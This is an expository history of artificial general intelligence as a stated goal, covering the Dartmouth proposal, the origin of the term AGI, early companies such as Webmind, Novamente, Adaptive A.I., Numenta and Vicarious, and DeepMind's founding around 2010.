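# Artificial general intelligence as the stated goal of early AI companies, and its reception around 2010

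## The aim of human-level machine intelligence and the name AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do the full range of cognitive tasks that humans can do. Definitions differ, some substantially, and no body has the authority to set a standard one. Around 2010 a few small companies, chief among them DeepMind in London, declared such a machine their goal, when most researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) avoided the subject in public and few investors would fund it. The goal was by then more than fifty years old, but the name was much newer. Researchers who disliked the name, or had never come across it, spoke of "human-level AI" and meant much the same thing.

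### The Dartmouth conjecture and the retreat from it

The field took its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), dated 31 August 1955. It suggested that ten men spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire studying "artificial intelligence". The proposers were John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth; Marvin Minsky, then at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester of IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The study would proceed on the conjecture that every aspect of learning, and every other feature of intelligence, can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it".

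The conjecture covers every feature of intelligence, so a machine that only played chess, however well, would not confirm it. If a precise description is enough, the hard part is finding that description. Accordingly, the proposers thought the main obstacle was less the machines' capacity than "our inability to write programs" that made full use of them. Their seven topics included language use, concept formation, creativity and self-improvement, and they thought a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself. For the summer, they claimed only that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on one or more of the problems.

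Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, recalls Minsky's 1967 prediction that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. She takes a generation to be thirty years and calls him clearly overoptimistic. Her judgment is fair, since she was still asking how close machines had come nearly two generations later. According to the encyclopedia article *Artificial general intelligence*, the first generation of AI researchers shared Minsky's optimism and were convinced that artificial general intelligence would exist in just a few decades.

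When human-level machines did not arrive, most of the field turned to other work. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction he has maintained since 2007 (Wang, 2007). He writes that mainstream AI gradually moved from general-purpose systems to special-purpose solutions for domain-specific problems, partly because researchers had come to see how difficult the original problem was. Goertzel, Hitzler and Hutter (2009) give the same reason in *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*. Wang adds that the change left behind a collection of loosely related subfields with no common foundation.

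These accounts come from people who wanted the field to return to its original aim, and who have some interest in presenting the change as a lapse. Human-level intelligence was the clear inspiration at the start, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) thinks it also drew most researchers into AI for the first sixty years. He attributes their failure to get anywhere near it to the difficulty of the goal, not to a lack of effort or talent. If he is right, many researchers of the narrow period still held the old aim, but had stopped working on it directly and, more importantly for the years around 2010, had stopped promising it.

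Difficulty is only part of the explanation. The Dartmouth proposal called a problem well-defined if a proposed answer could be tested mechanically for validity. Chess meets that condition, and transcribing a recorded sentence nearly does. Because intelligence as a whole does not meet it, a researcher who works on it has trouble showing a colleague or a funder that this year's program is better than last year's. The best-known test for the whole was Alan Turing's, in which a machine passes if a human judge who converses with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, asked how well the test helped AI researchers make progress. He reported that its critics complained it was too behavioural, too much about language and not grounded in the physical world, and then, paradoxically, called for tests that were even broader and harder to pass.

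### Nilsson's employment test

Some senior figures had never accepted the retreat. In his 1973 paper *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, objected to studying the mind one isolated phenomenon at a time. By Wang's account, calls for general-purpose systems reappeared both inside and outside the mainstream between roughly 2004 and 2007, encouraged by a series of anniversaries at which people took stock. Ronald Brachman used his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society in the United States, to argue for putting the separate pieces of AI back together. Minsky published *The Emotion Machine*, a book on common sense and the human mind, in 2006. Wang judges that human-level AI became "less taboo" in these years, though still far from popular.

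Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the early leaders of AI, made the most useful of these interventions. In "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", published in the society's *AI Magazine* in 2005, he argued that human-level AI would have an observable consequence, because machines could then do most of the work that people do for pay. He therefore suggested replacing Turing's test with what he called the employment test. To pass it, "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*. Progress could be measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably.

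The main defect of Turing's test as a guide for research is that a machine either passes or fails. This measure is a fraction, so it can rise in small steps. It also doesn't depend on conversation or imitation, since an automated bookkeeper need not pass for human. But the fraction can also rise without any general intelligence, as engineers build special-purpose machines for one job after another. Nilsson saw this and argued against that approach. He wanted general-purpose, educable systems with a limited set of built-in abilities, which people could then teach to do any of thousands of jobs. The paper therefore proposes both a measure and a method, and the measure alone does not favour the method. A smaller difficulty is that humans no longer ordinarily perform a job once machines have taken it over, so anyone applying the test would have to fix the list of jobs at some date.

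In 2008 Nilsson lectured Stanford students on possible approaches to human-level AI. His *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008) began from Turing's result that a single universal machine can do the work of all the others. People who used the term AGI also took up his employment test. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute until that year, compared it with other tests. One was the coffee test, which goes back to a 2007 remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak that nobody would ever build a robot able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Another was a robot that enrols at a university, takes classes as humans do and earns a degree. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks the employment test as more demanding than either, and treats Nilsson's "human-level AI" and its own "AGI" as the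 same thing. The ranking seems right. The Foresight Institute's writer pointed out that making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is one special case of what Nilsson asked for.

### Where the name came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war, which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland presented as a poster at the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology in 1997. Gubrud examined how the balance between states would change if they acquired self-replicating machines that could build weapons molecule by molecule. He feared an arms race in which each side would have strong reasons to strike first. He included AI because it could lead to the same dilemma: an army and an industry that no longer needed people could expand without being limited by tiredness, reluctance or the need for training.

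Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can take the place of a human mind at almost any stage of industrial or military work. He added that such systems need not be modelled on the brain or be "conscious", as long as they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle. This criterion is close to the test Nilsson proposed eight years later, though Gubrud was writing about international security. Gubrud also observed that reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it, because a machine does not need rest and can be copied without a twenty-year education.

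Nobody seems to have taken the phrase up from him, and the people who popularised it arrived at it separately. In a blog post of 28 August 2011, *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who ran a small company called Novamente, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were putting together a book about ways to build AI that could match or exceed people across a wide range of abilities. Their provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial, since it implied that other AI work was something less. He emailed friends for better ideas, and Shane Legg, who had earlier worked for him and would co-found DeepMind in 2010, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but preferred it to the other suggestions. He liked its link with the recognised term AI and its echo of the "g factor", the psychologists' name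 for the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

Goertzel claims only to have spread the term and "sort of" commissioned it. He credits Gubrud with the earlier use, which he says somebody pointed out to him a few years later. *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI*, a short history from 2024, dates the coinage to 2007 and the book Goertzel edited with Pennachin, which is ten years too late. It also quotes the editors' definition of AGI as, loosely speaking, AI with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts. Gubrud's definition does not require any self-understanding, only that systems can do the work.

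Goertzel's memory has misled people about when he met Gubrud. He writes that the two, who worked only a few miles apart in Maryland, never met until Gubrud came to the second AGI conference "in 2010". The second conference was in Arlington, Virginia, in March 2009, and the 2010 meeting was the third, in Lugano, Switzerland. Goertzel tells the story to show how little people around Washington know of each other's work, which fits a meeting in Arlington, so the correct year is probably 2009. The claim that they met there at all rests on Goertzel's word. The AGI Conference's *The Future of AI* gives the programme for the workshop on the last day, where a paper like Gubrud's would have belonged, and does not list him among the speakers.

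### A book, a workshop and a yearly conference

Wang says that work on the book *Artificial General Intelligence* began in 2001 and that it came out in 2006. Goertzel's post gives the publication year as 2005, and the 2024 history gives it as 2007. Most of the chapters dated from 2002 and 2003. They included a fair amount of mathematical theory about machines with nearly unlimited computing power, as well as descriptions of a few practical projects at an early stage.

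Goertzel's circle held its first workshop on 20 and 21 May 2006. According to LaBlogga's *Seminal Singularity and AGI events* (2006), a blog post from the second day, it took place in North Bethesda, Maryland, a week after the Singularity Summit at Stanford, a meeting for people who expected machine intelligence to upend human affairs. The blogger thought both events seminal but complained that the thinkers were isolated and mostly did not collaborate, and that theoreticians were biased against doing anything. By Wang's count, about forty researchers came to the workshop, and not all of them were outsiders. KurzweilAI's *PowerPoints for First Artificial General Intelligence workshop available* (2006) lists speakers from IBM, the University of Memphis, Temple and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, along with Goertzel and others from small companies. The organisers declared that AI was "poised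 to make a transition" from highly specialised problem solving to human-level intelligence. This forecast was premature for the field as a whole. Wang explains that mainstream AI researchers did not share the organisers' outlook, so the organisers set up their own conferences and journal.

The proceedings came out as *Advances in artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Wang, 2007). In the introduction, the editors replied to the objections they met most often, including that AGI is impossible, that there is no such thing as general intelligence, that special-purpose systems do better, that it is too early, that it is all hype, and that it is dangerous. These objections cannot all be true, since AGI could not be dangerous if it were impossible. The list gives a fair idea of the criticism AGI researchers heard in those years.

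The first full conference took place at the University of Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008. It was held "in cooperation with AAAI", according to the AGI Conference's *The First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-08)*, so the mainstream society was willing to be associated with it. The meeting in Arlington a year later drew 67 submissions, of which the organisers accepted 33 as full papers and 13 as position papers. Goertzel (2009), in *Roadmap for Artificial General Intelligence*, put the attendance at 100, mostly from universities, with some from Google, GE and AT&T and a good number of entrepreneurs. He chaired the conference and warned readers that his delight in it was "rather subjective". The organisers offered sponsorships from $1,000 to $10,000. The final day's workshop was about how success would affect society, and the announced talks included James Albus's "If AGI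 does all the jobs, how will people get income?" The conference has met every year since, and the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* began to appear in 2009. By 2010 the field had a research community, though a very small one.

### Strong AI, narrow AI and the word "general"

AGI is easily confused with "strong AI", a term the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used for roughly the same thing. Philosophers had already given that term another meaning. In 1980 John Searle used it for the thesis, which he was attacking, that a computer running the right program literally has a mind, with understanding and other mental states. (Goertzel's paraphrase, that whatever behaves as if it has a mind should count as having one, is a little loose, and so is his calling it Searle's hypothesis.) Searle's thesis is about whether a machine has a mind, whereas AGI concerns what a machine can do. Gubrud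 remarked that his systems need not be conscious, so one could build an AGI and still think Searle right. Conversely, a defender of strong AI could credit Searle's example program with understanding, although it did nothing except answer questions about short stories.

Goertzel also had a more diplomatic reason for avoiding the term "strong AI". Its opposite is "weak AI", and he thought it needlessly insulting to call existing systems weak when IBM's Deep Blue, for example, was a rather strong chess player. Goertzel and colleagues instead use "narrow AI" for systems that display intelligence on specific, highly constrained tasks, which doesn't imply that the systems perform badly. Deep Blue was narrow because it could only play chess, even though it played better than any human.

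How general a system must be to count as an AGI is less clear, and AGI researchers themselves disagreed about it. Wang insists that nobody in the field ever proposed a machine that can solve every problem, although critics have often attacked that idea. Some researchers meant a machine that can solve whatever humans can solve, which is the intuitive reading and the one that fits the employment test. Others meant a machine that can solve every problem a computer can solve in principle. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, is an example. It is exactly defined, but it is uncomputable, so no one can ever run it. Legg and Hutter worked together to collect more than seventy definitions of intelligence and devised a formal measure of their own.

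Wang and Goertzel based their definition of AGI on the ability to learn. They wrote in 2007 that an AGI need not solve all kinds of problems, but "it has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". Such a machine might be able to do very little when first switched on. Nilsson's educable systems would count as AGI by this definition long before they had learned enough jobs to pass his test.

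## Companies that sought general intelligence before or alongside DeepMind

Goertzel spent the late 1990s trying to build the kind of machine that he and Wang described in 2007, which starts out knowing little and learns the rest. He did this as a commercial venture, with investors' money. Between 2001 and 2010, at least three other companies set out with related aims. Each needed a source of income while the research went on.

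### Webmind

In late 1996 Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst, came across Goertzel's writing on the Web while he was a research fellow in Perth, Australia. The next year they started Intelligenesis Corporation in New York, later renamed Webmind after its software. Shane Legg, later of DeepMind, worked there. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) writes that he had set out to create and sell "the world's first truly intelligent computer program". He dated the essay 9 April 2001, a week after the company closed, so his memory was fresh. But he was still telephoning possible investors and had reason to make the software look nearly finished.

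In the notice that warned of its bankruptcy, Webmind said its main software, the AI Engine, was intended to display "true human-level intelligence" when complete, and scheduled its completion for mid-2002. Goertzel called this goal "real AI". In *Webmind*, Goertzel (2001) used the term for programs with general intelligence, self-awareness, autonomy, and integrated thought, perception and action. He conceded that such programs were "still basically the stuff of science fiction".

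The method came from four academic books in which Goertzel had treated the mind as a large population of small agents. Each agent acts more or less independently, recognises patterns in the others and creates new agents, and larger patterns of organisation emerge from this activity. By his own account, the theory did not explain how to build a thinking machine. A prototype he wrote in 1994 did little before it ran out of memory. From 1999 the engineers put more effort into specialised agents and grouped them in modules for reasoning, language, learning and motivation. Some agents found loose associations that guided the reasoning agents, which also evaluated new concepts proposed by a process modelled on natural selection. Pei Wang, the company's first paid employee, contributed much of the reasoning system.

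The team had the most trouble with language. They first tried to have the system learn it from patterns in texts, which did not work well, and then loaded databases of rules written by linguists. Eventually they decided that the system would have to learn as a child does. "Baby Webmind" was to share a simple simulated world of files and directories with its teachers and use analogies with that world to understand human talk, for example by comparing moving house to moving a file. The company closed before this part worked.

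At the start of 2001 the engineers finished version 0.5, the first in which all the modules ran together. It was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously, and its slowness also made it impractical to run the experiments needed to tune its hundreds of interacting settings. Goertzel nevertheless called it three-quarters finished. That fraction can only refer to the code his design required. It is a poor guide to how close the system was to thinking, because no one had begun teaching it.

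The money came in small amounts and usually late. Pazer's family provided the seed funding in early 1998, enough for a few months. A column in the *Wall Street Journal* then brought in wealthy readers, a friend made a large loan, and a small Chicago venture firm invested in early 1999. Andrew Siciliano, the former head of foreign exchange at the bank UBS, became chief executive that year and invested his own money, as did his associates. Goertzel thought only a few of the early investors understood the project. One partner in the Chicago firm told prospects that if the scientists succeeded they would be incredibly rich, and that if not they could say they had been in on "a really interesting swindle". This was in the middle of the Internet bubble, and Goertzel wrote in 2001 that investors would by then laugh at a founder who made the same pitch.

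Intelligenesis said less to customers about thinking machines. The trade reporter John Rogers presented Webmind as a tool for financial institutions that struggled to turn news and research into a trading strategy. When Intelligenesis announced Siciliano's appointment, Goertzel said that the company needed to focus its applications on finance for the time being while continuing the core AI work. But the engineers found that they could predict markets from news with a simpler system that left out most of the AI Engine, and this became the Market Predictor. Their program for sorting documents into categories also used only pieces of the engine, though the engine later supplied it with rules about how words and concepts are related. Goertzel, the only source for these figures, says that the sorting program reached 98 per cent accuracy while competitors managed 40 to 60. The customers included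 the US office of a large Swiss bank and several Internet companies, many of which stopped buying when the market collapsed.

Webmind employed 130 people at one point, 60 of them in Belo Horizonte, Brazil. From the summer of 2000 it negotiated for eight months with an overseas media company, which withdrew while arranging to wire the money. Part of a replacement funding round then also fell through. Goertzel concluded that the company should have sold harder ("it's the marketing, stupid"), even if that meant having a few fewer scientists. He also concluded, in some tension with this, that he should have asked in 1998 for five years of funding, as designers of new computer chips sometimes got, and left selling until later.

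### Novamente and OpenCog

About a dozen former Webmind staff soon turned to a narrower goal at Cognitive Bioscience, where Goertzel was chief executive. The firm's *Business Plan Executive Summary*, dated 23 June 2001, proposed to dominate the market for software that analyses gene and protein data. The same year, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who had managed the Brazilian engineers, started again on a general system, which they named Novamente, Portuguese for "again". Goertzel also received a $100,000 grant that year from the foundation of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier later convicted of sex offences.

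The company Novamente supported itself with applications. The Lifeboat Foundation's biographical page *Dr. Ben Goertzel* lists software that answers questions in ordinary language. It also lists a sister firm, Biomind, that licensed data-analysis software to the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and the Centers for Disease Control. In 2008 Goertzel's group released part of the Novamente code as OpenCog, an open-source project that outside programmers could join.

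In October 2010, as DeepMind was starting up in London, Goertzel estimated on his blog what fast progress towards AGI would cost. He and his co-authors had just finished a 900-page manuscript describing CogPrime, the design that OpenCog was meant to implement. The target was an "AGI toddler", a robot or animated character that could respond sensibly to a request to build something surprising out of blocks. He thought that work could then continue towards adult intelligence.

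He wanted about ten AI programmers, five more to make the software run efficiently across many machines, five people for robotics and five to build a virtual world. A system administrator, two testers, a project manager and a "Minister of Information" to manage the documentation brought the total to 30, and he, Pennachin and a business manager made it 33. At $130,000 each, salaries came to $4.3 million a year. He rounded this up to $5 million to cover equipment and an office, or $25 million over five years. The same project would cost about $35 million in Silicon Valley, $13 million outside the United States, and perhaps $10 million if it relied more on local staff. He had introduced the robotics and virtual-world teams as alternatives but counted both, so the estimate is a little high. The schedule is far less certain. He guessed that the toddler would take five years, allowed that it might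 take three or as many as eight, and admitted that several research problems, each the size of a doctoral thesis, were still open.

He had funding, not quite confirmed, for a handful of people to work full time for two years on an OpenCog application that was "fairly AGI-ish". Some graduate students at Xiamen University were using OpenCog to control robots, and Novamente could pay for small improvements when a customer's project needed them. He estimated that his colleagues had implemented perhaps 40 per cent of the design since 2001. They had chosen which parts to build largely for their usefulness to Novamente's application projects, and he did not think the result was the best platform for AGI. This admission is more credible than his forecasts because it counts against his own project.

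Goertzel had spoken to quite a few people who could have paid the whole sum. He reported that they were interested but not confident, and that the AI expert at the local university was likely to tell them human-level AI was centuries away. He concluded that to attract the money he needed a demonstration that would do for AGI what Sputnik had done for space flight, but that he could not build one without funding. An anonymous reader was glad he lacked the money, arguing that nobody yet knew how to make such a system safe.

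The manuscript came out in 2014 as *Engineering General Intelligence*. By 2018, OpenCog was one component of the software behind Sophia, a talking robot from Hanson Robotics, where Goertzel was chief scientist. Many experts dismissed Sophia as a publicity stunt. Goertzel also founded SingularityNET, a network for trading AI services over a blockchain.

### Adaptive A.I.

Peter Voss listed a software company on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange, sold it, and then spent ten years studying intelligence, according to Emerj's undated interview *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22*. In December 2001, eight months after Webmind closed, he founded Adaptive A.I. Inc. in California to build a general-purpose AI engine.

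Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, set out the plan in a chapter for Goertzel and Pennachin's book. He defined general intelligence by the ability to learn, much as Goertzel and Wang would in 2007. He called his planned system an AGI, but the prototype was to reach only "roughly animal level" ability. He argued for starting there because higher animals and humans differ rather little in their genes and separated recently in evolutionary time, so high-level thought should need only modest additions to animal cognition. He expected abstract thought, language and logic to follow as elaborations of the same basic abilities, and called pursuing robotics, language or logic at this stage "a costly sideshow".

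Voss admitted that the last step was controversial, and it is the weak one. The small genetic difference between apes and people shows that this step was short for evolution, which started from a working ape. Voss first had to build a system with an ape's intelligence, and the last step may still be long for an engineer who does not know which part to change.

The engine was a single network that stored everything the system had learned. It took in data through plug-in sensors and recorded each observation as a list of feature values. If a new pattern fell within a set tolerance of an old one, the program merged the two, and it deleted patterns that turned out not to matter. Activating one pattern partly activated those linked to it, so that context could settle an ambiguous case. Voss ran the prototype on an ordinary PC and tested it in a two-dimensional virtual world. In one planned test,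 the engine would monitor a building, learn its normal state from exposure alone and minor faults from a few examples, and raise the alarm at anything else. In another, a trainer would teach it the names of at least a hundred objects by voice. The aim was for one engine to do both tasks without being reprogrammed, though a purpose-built program could have handled either one.

Voss meant to keep commercial performance on a separate track from the research, but the company eventually sold language technology, the ability he had put off. In 2008, according to a Lifeboat Foundation biography (others give 2009), he launched Smart Action Company to automate call centres with technology from Adaptive A.I. His pitch, he told Emerj, was that people hate it when a computer answers the phone, and "we'll have you hate it less". He also said that coding human knowledge into a system by hand is always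 a quicker and cheaper way to get good results, so a company under "tremendous commercial pressures" drifts away from generality. To counter this, he used the call business to pay for a separate research company, AGI Innovations, which he started in 2013. An assistant named Aigo followed in 2017.

*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) turned this experience into a general explanation, which it called "the Narrow AI trap". A team that has to show results soon will let its programmers work out how to solve a particular problem, so the intelligence stays in the programmers instead of going into the machine. Voss and Jovanović think well-funded teams working towards benchmarks also fall into the trap.

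Their account simplifies the history. They write that by 2001 several researchers had independently decided to return to the field's original aim, and they credit Voss, Goertzel and Legg jointly with the term AGI. They also say that McCarthy expected to achieve general machine intelligence within a few months, which the Dartmouth proposal did not promise. But Voss's chapter, written at the time, supports their main point. In it he complained that the uninitiated assumed everyone in AI was working on general intelligence, when very few people were.

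### Numenta

Voss thought that copying the brain was like building an aircraft by reverse-engineering a bird. Jeff Hawkins, already known for the PalmPilot handheld computer, took the opposite view. In *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee, he argued that AI researchers had gone wrong by ignoring the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In 2005 he founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky, his business partner at Palm, and Dileep George, a Stanford graduate student.

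Hawkins regards the neocortex as a memory that makes predictions. Each region learns which patterns tend to follow one another. When it recognises a sequence, it passes a single stable label to the region above. That region learns sequences of these labels and sends its predictions back down. In his view, understanding a scene means predicting it correctly. Numenta's programmers implemented this scheme in software and called it hierarchical temporal memory.

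Numenta did not make human-level intelligence its goal. Hawkins spoke of building intelligent machines, but he judged intelligence by prediction, not behaviour, and so did not accept Turing's test as a measure of it. He expected such machines to have senses unlike ours and to lack human drives and emotions. In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* asked well-known technologists about the Singularity, the upheaval that futurists expect once machines design ever better machines. Hawkins answered that such a runaway would never happen, because a machine, like a person, needs time to train in each field. He also predicted machines that would understand the world by the methods humans use, and some that would talk. He seems to have expected something close to AGI in the long run, but he did not present it as Numenta's product.

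The founders could be patient because the company relied largely on their own money and that of private backers. In 2007 it released its tools for researchers to try. Its main commercial product, Grok, learned the normal behaviour of a stream of data, such as the load on a server, and flagged departures from it. Grok never became a large business, and Numenta made its code open source in 2013. Hawkins published a revised version of the theory in 2021, and in 2024 the company began an open-source project to build learning systems on it.

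### Vicarious

George left Numenta and in 2010 founded Vicarious in the San Francisco Bay Area with the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix. They still took the neocortex as their guide but made a bolder claim for the approach than Numenta had. Early announcements described software that would think and learn like a human, and the company later said its goal was human-level intelligence in vision, language and motor control. Of the four efforts, Vicarious described its goal in terms closest to what DeepMind's founders were telling their investors.

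Vicarious and DeepMind also shared some investors, including Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm, which backed both early on. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Vicarious at the start, and his philanthropic organisation Good Ventures led a $15 million round in 2012. Investors including Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk put in a further $40 million in March 2014, weeks after Google bought DeepMind. Together the two rounds came to more than twice what Goertzel had asked for in 2010. Investors were thus willing to put that much money into a goal much like his, though they gave it to founders who started with computer vision and had Silicon Valley connections.

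Vicarious had no product to sell in these years. Its best-known result was a program that read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The company announced the program in 2013, and George and his colleagues published the method in *Science* in 2017. Their model represented a letter by its outline and surface, so it could learn the letter's shape from a few examples. It solved about two-thirds of the puzzles in one widely used system. This was an advance in learning from little data, but only on one narrow task.

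In the later 2010s Vicarious turned to industrial robots, charging customers for work such as picking and packing goods. In 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought Vicarious for a reported $100 million, less than investors had put into it. George and several of his researchers went to DeepMind.

### Stated goals and paid work

Webmind and Vicarious stated most plainly that they aimed to build a human-level machine, and Webmind did so explicitly in writing. Voss used the term AGI from 2002 but promised to build an animal-level system first. Hawkins promised intelligence without comparing it to that of people. None of the founders hid the aim from investors, but they said less about it to customers, since a bank that wanted its documents sorted, for example, had no reason to care about it.

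By their founders' own accounts, paid work displaced the goal of general intelligence most clearly at Novamente and Adaptive A.I. At Novamente, customers' needs in effect determined which parts of the design were written, and at Adaptive A.I., Voss needed a second company to get back to research. Webmind is a more mixed case. Its products dropped the general part of the technology, but a team of about 45 kept working on the AI Engine to the end, and the company failed because its funding stopped and, if anything, because it sold too little. At Numenta, commercial work stayed small and the founders' money protected work on the theory.

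Vicarious is a difficult case for Goertzel's view that what he lacked was five years of secure funding. It had funding for roughly that long, and more money than he ever asked for, but still ended up selling robot labour. Patient investors may be necessary for a company pursuing general intelligence, but the example of Vicarious suggests that they only delay the need to find something it can sell.

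## How DeepMind stated its goal in 2010

Before he founded DeepMind, Demis Hassabis ran a game studio, Elixir. He had written *Theme Park*, a hit game about running an amusement park, as a teenager, and he started Elixir in 1998. The studio concentrated on its most ambitious game, *Republic: The Revolution*, an intricate political simulation that was much harder to program than he had expected. Elixir eventually released a pared-down version to lukewarm reviews, and Hassabis closed the studio in April 2005. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google*, an article for the magazine *1843* written five years after Google bought DeepMind, that Hassabis then needed only an understanding of the human brain before he could attempt AGI.

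### Three founders and two dates

Hassabis began a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL) in 2005. In one widely cited paper he showed that people with amnesia also have difficulty imagining new experiences, which suggests that the brain uses memory to imagine scenes. By 2010 he was a research fellow at UCL's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, where he had met Shane Legg.

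Legg, a New Zealander, had belonged to the AGI circle almost from the start. He had worked at Webmind, suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel and, in 2008, completed his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*. At the Gatsby Unit he worked under Peter Dayan, who studied how brains learn from reward. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, was not a scientist. According to Hodson, he was a friend of Hassabis, who while still at school had told him that the world needed grand simulations to solve its toughest social problems.

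Blog reviews of Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, repeat some of its details about how he recruited Suleyman and Legg. According to tianpan.co (2026), Hassabis recruited Suleyman with a pitch at a poker game. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, he turned to Legg because David Silver, a friend from his student days at Cambridge, was still upset about his experience at Elixir. If so, the grievance did not last, since Silver later led DeepMind's work on the board game Go.

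Sources disagree about whether the company dates from September or November 2010, and both months have a basis in the official register. Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* shows that the company was incorporated on 23 September 2010 as Friars 2022 Limited and changed its name on 15 November. The numbered name suggests an off-the-shelf company, which lawyers set up in advance and hand over when a client needs one. Entries from 8 December fit this reading. That day the company filed papers replacing its original director with Hassabis and naming Suleyman as secretary, and Companies House recorded the departure of a professional secretarial firm and a move from the registered address in Cambridge.

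The September date is therefore probably when an empty shell company was incorporated. DeepMind's *Unaudited Financial Statements* (2012) begin on that day, which may be why some histories use it. Hodson gives 15 November as the official founding, which is the better date because it is the first on which the register connects the company with DeepMind. Legg's appointment as a director reached the register only in January 2012, but he was already signing research papers from DeepMind by September 2011.

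### "Solve intelligence"

In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalled that the whole business plan he presented to Britain's few venture capitalists was "step one, solve intelligence, step two, use it to solve everything else". He said that people were "quite confused" but that "we really meant it".

Hassabis explained that by solving intelligence, the founders meant building AGI and, ideally, finding out what intelligence is along the way. The second step was to apply AGI to other problems, and he had science and medicine in mind. If a machine could learn almost anything, people could apply it to almost anything. He found too many of the big scientific questions interesting to choose one, so he decided to build a tool that would help the best scientists with all of them.

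The two steps did not happen in that order. DeepMind's best-known contribution to science is AlphaFold, which predicts proteins' three-dimensional shapes. It is a narrow system in Goertzel's sense, and DeepMind released it well before anyone there claimed to have built an AGI. It also depended on about 150,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over some fifty years, which Hassabis gives as a reason for releasing the results free of charge. So this part of "everything else" did not require general intelligence, and learning ability alone would not have been enough without the data.

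The evidence for the slogan comes from later accounts. Hodson, writing around 2019, reported that the mission statement was the same as at the founding, and Hassabis repeated it in 2026. The slogan does not appear in an interview he gave in August 2010 or in a blogger's summary of his talk that month, though the interview uses the term AGI throughout.

The founders' wording seems to have depended on the audience. They spoke of AGI to futurists and, if Hassabis remembers correctly, of solving intelligence to British investors. In the introduction to an academic paper, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) wrote of "strong" artificial intelligence and "generally intelligent machines", and did not use the term AGI, which many researchers associated with cranks. Hodson also reports that Hassabis had sketched a business model before the sale to Google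 in which DeepMind would design games to pay for research. Hodson writes that in later years the company controlled its announcements carefully because it feared scaring the public with the prospect of AGI.

These differences probably do not reflect different aims, because Hassabis treats "solve intelligence" and "build AGI" as equivalent. But "build AGI" commits a company to more, because it requires a machine, whereas a company could claim some success in solving intelligence by explaining how people learn.

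### The talk at the Singularity Summit

Hassabis gave the fullest public statement of his approach on 14 August 2010 at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, which he also attended to find an investor. By Hodson's account, he paused just before saying "AGI", as though realising that he was saying his ambition out loud. His opening slide showed the new company's name and logo. This was the first public mention of DeepMind, five weeks before Friars 2022 Limited existed.

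Hodson gives the title of Hassabis's talk at the 2010 Singularity Summit as "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists it as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI", which describes his argument better. Hassabis presented his approach as a middle course between two others that he thought had failed or would take too long.

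In the first of these, symbolic AI, researchers try to write down the rules a system needs to think as a person does. The grammar databases that Webmind loaded are a small example. Hassabis said that this approach had been popular in the 1980s and 1990s but had not produced the desired results, and that the brain's mental architecture was too subtle for anyone to describe in such rules. One viewer, htmwatch (2010), a blogger who followed Numenta's software, noted a further complaint, that traditional AI had for decades ignored the human brain, the only known example of high-level intelligence.

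His objection is compatible with the Dartmouth conjecture, which requires only that a precise description of intelligence exist. A machine might learn one that no programmer could write. At Stanford in 2026, Hassabis illustrated the point with IBM's Deep Blue, whose programmers supplied chess knowledge by hand and added very fast search. As a student in 1997, he was more impressed by Garry Kasparov, whom it beat. Kasparov could nearly match the machine at chess and could also speak five languages and drive a car.

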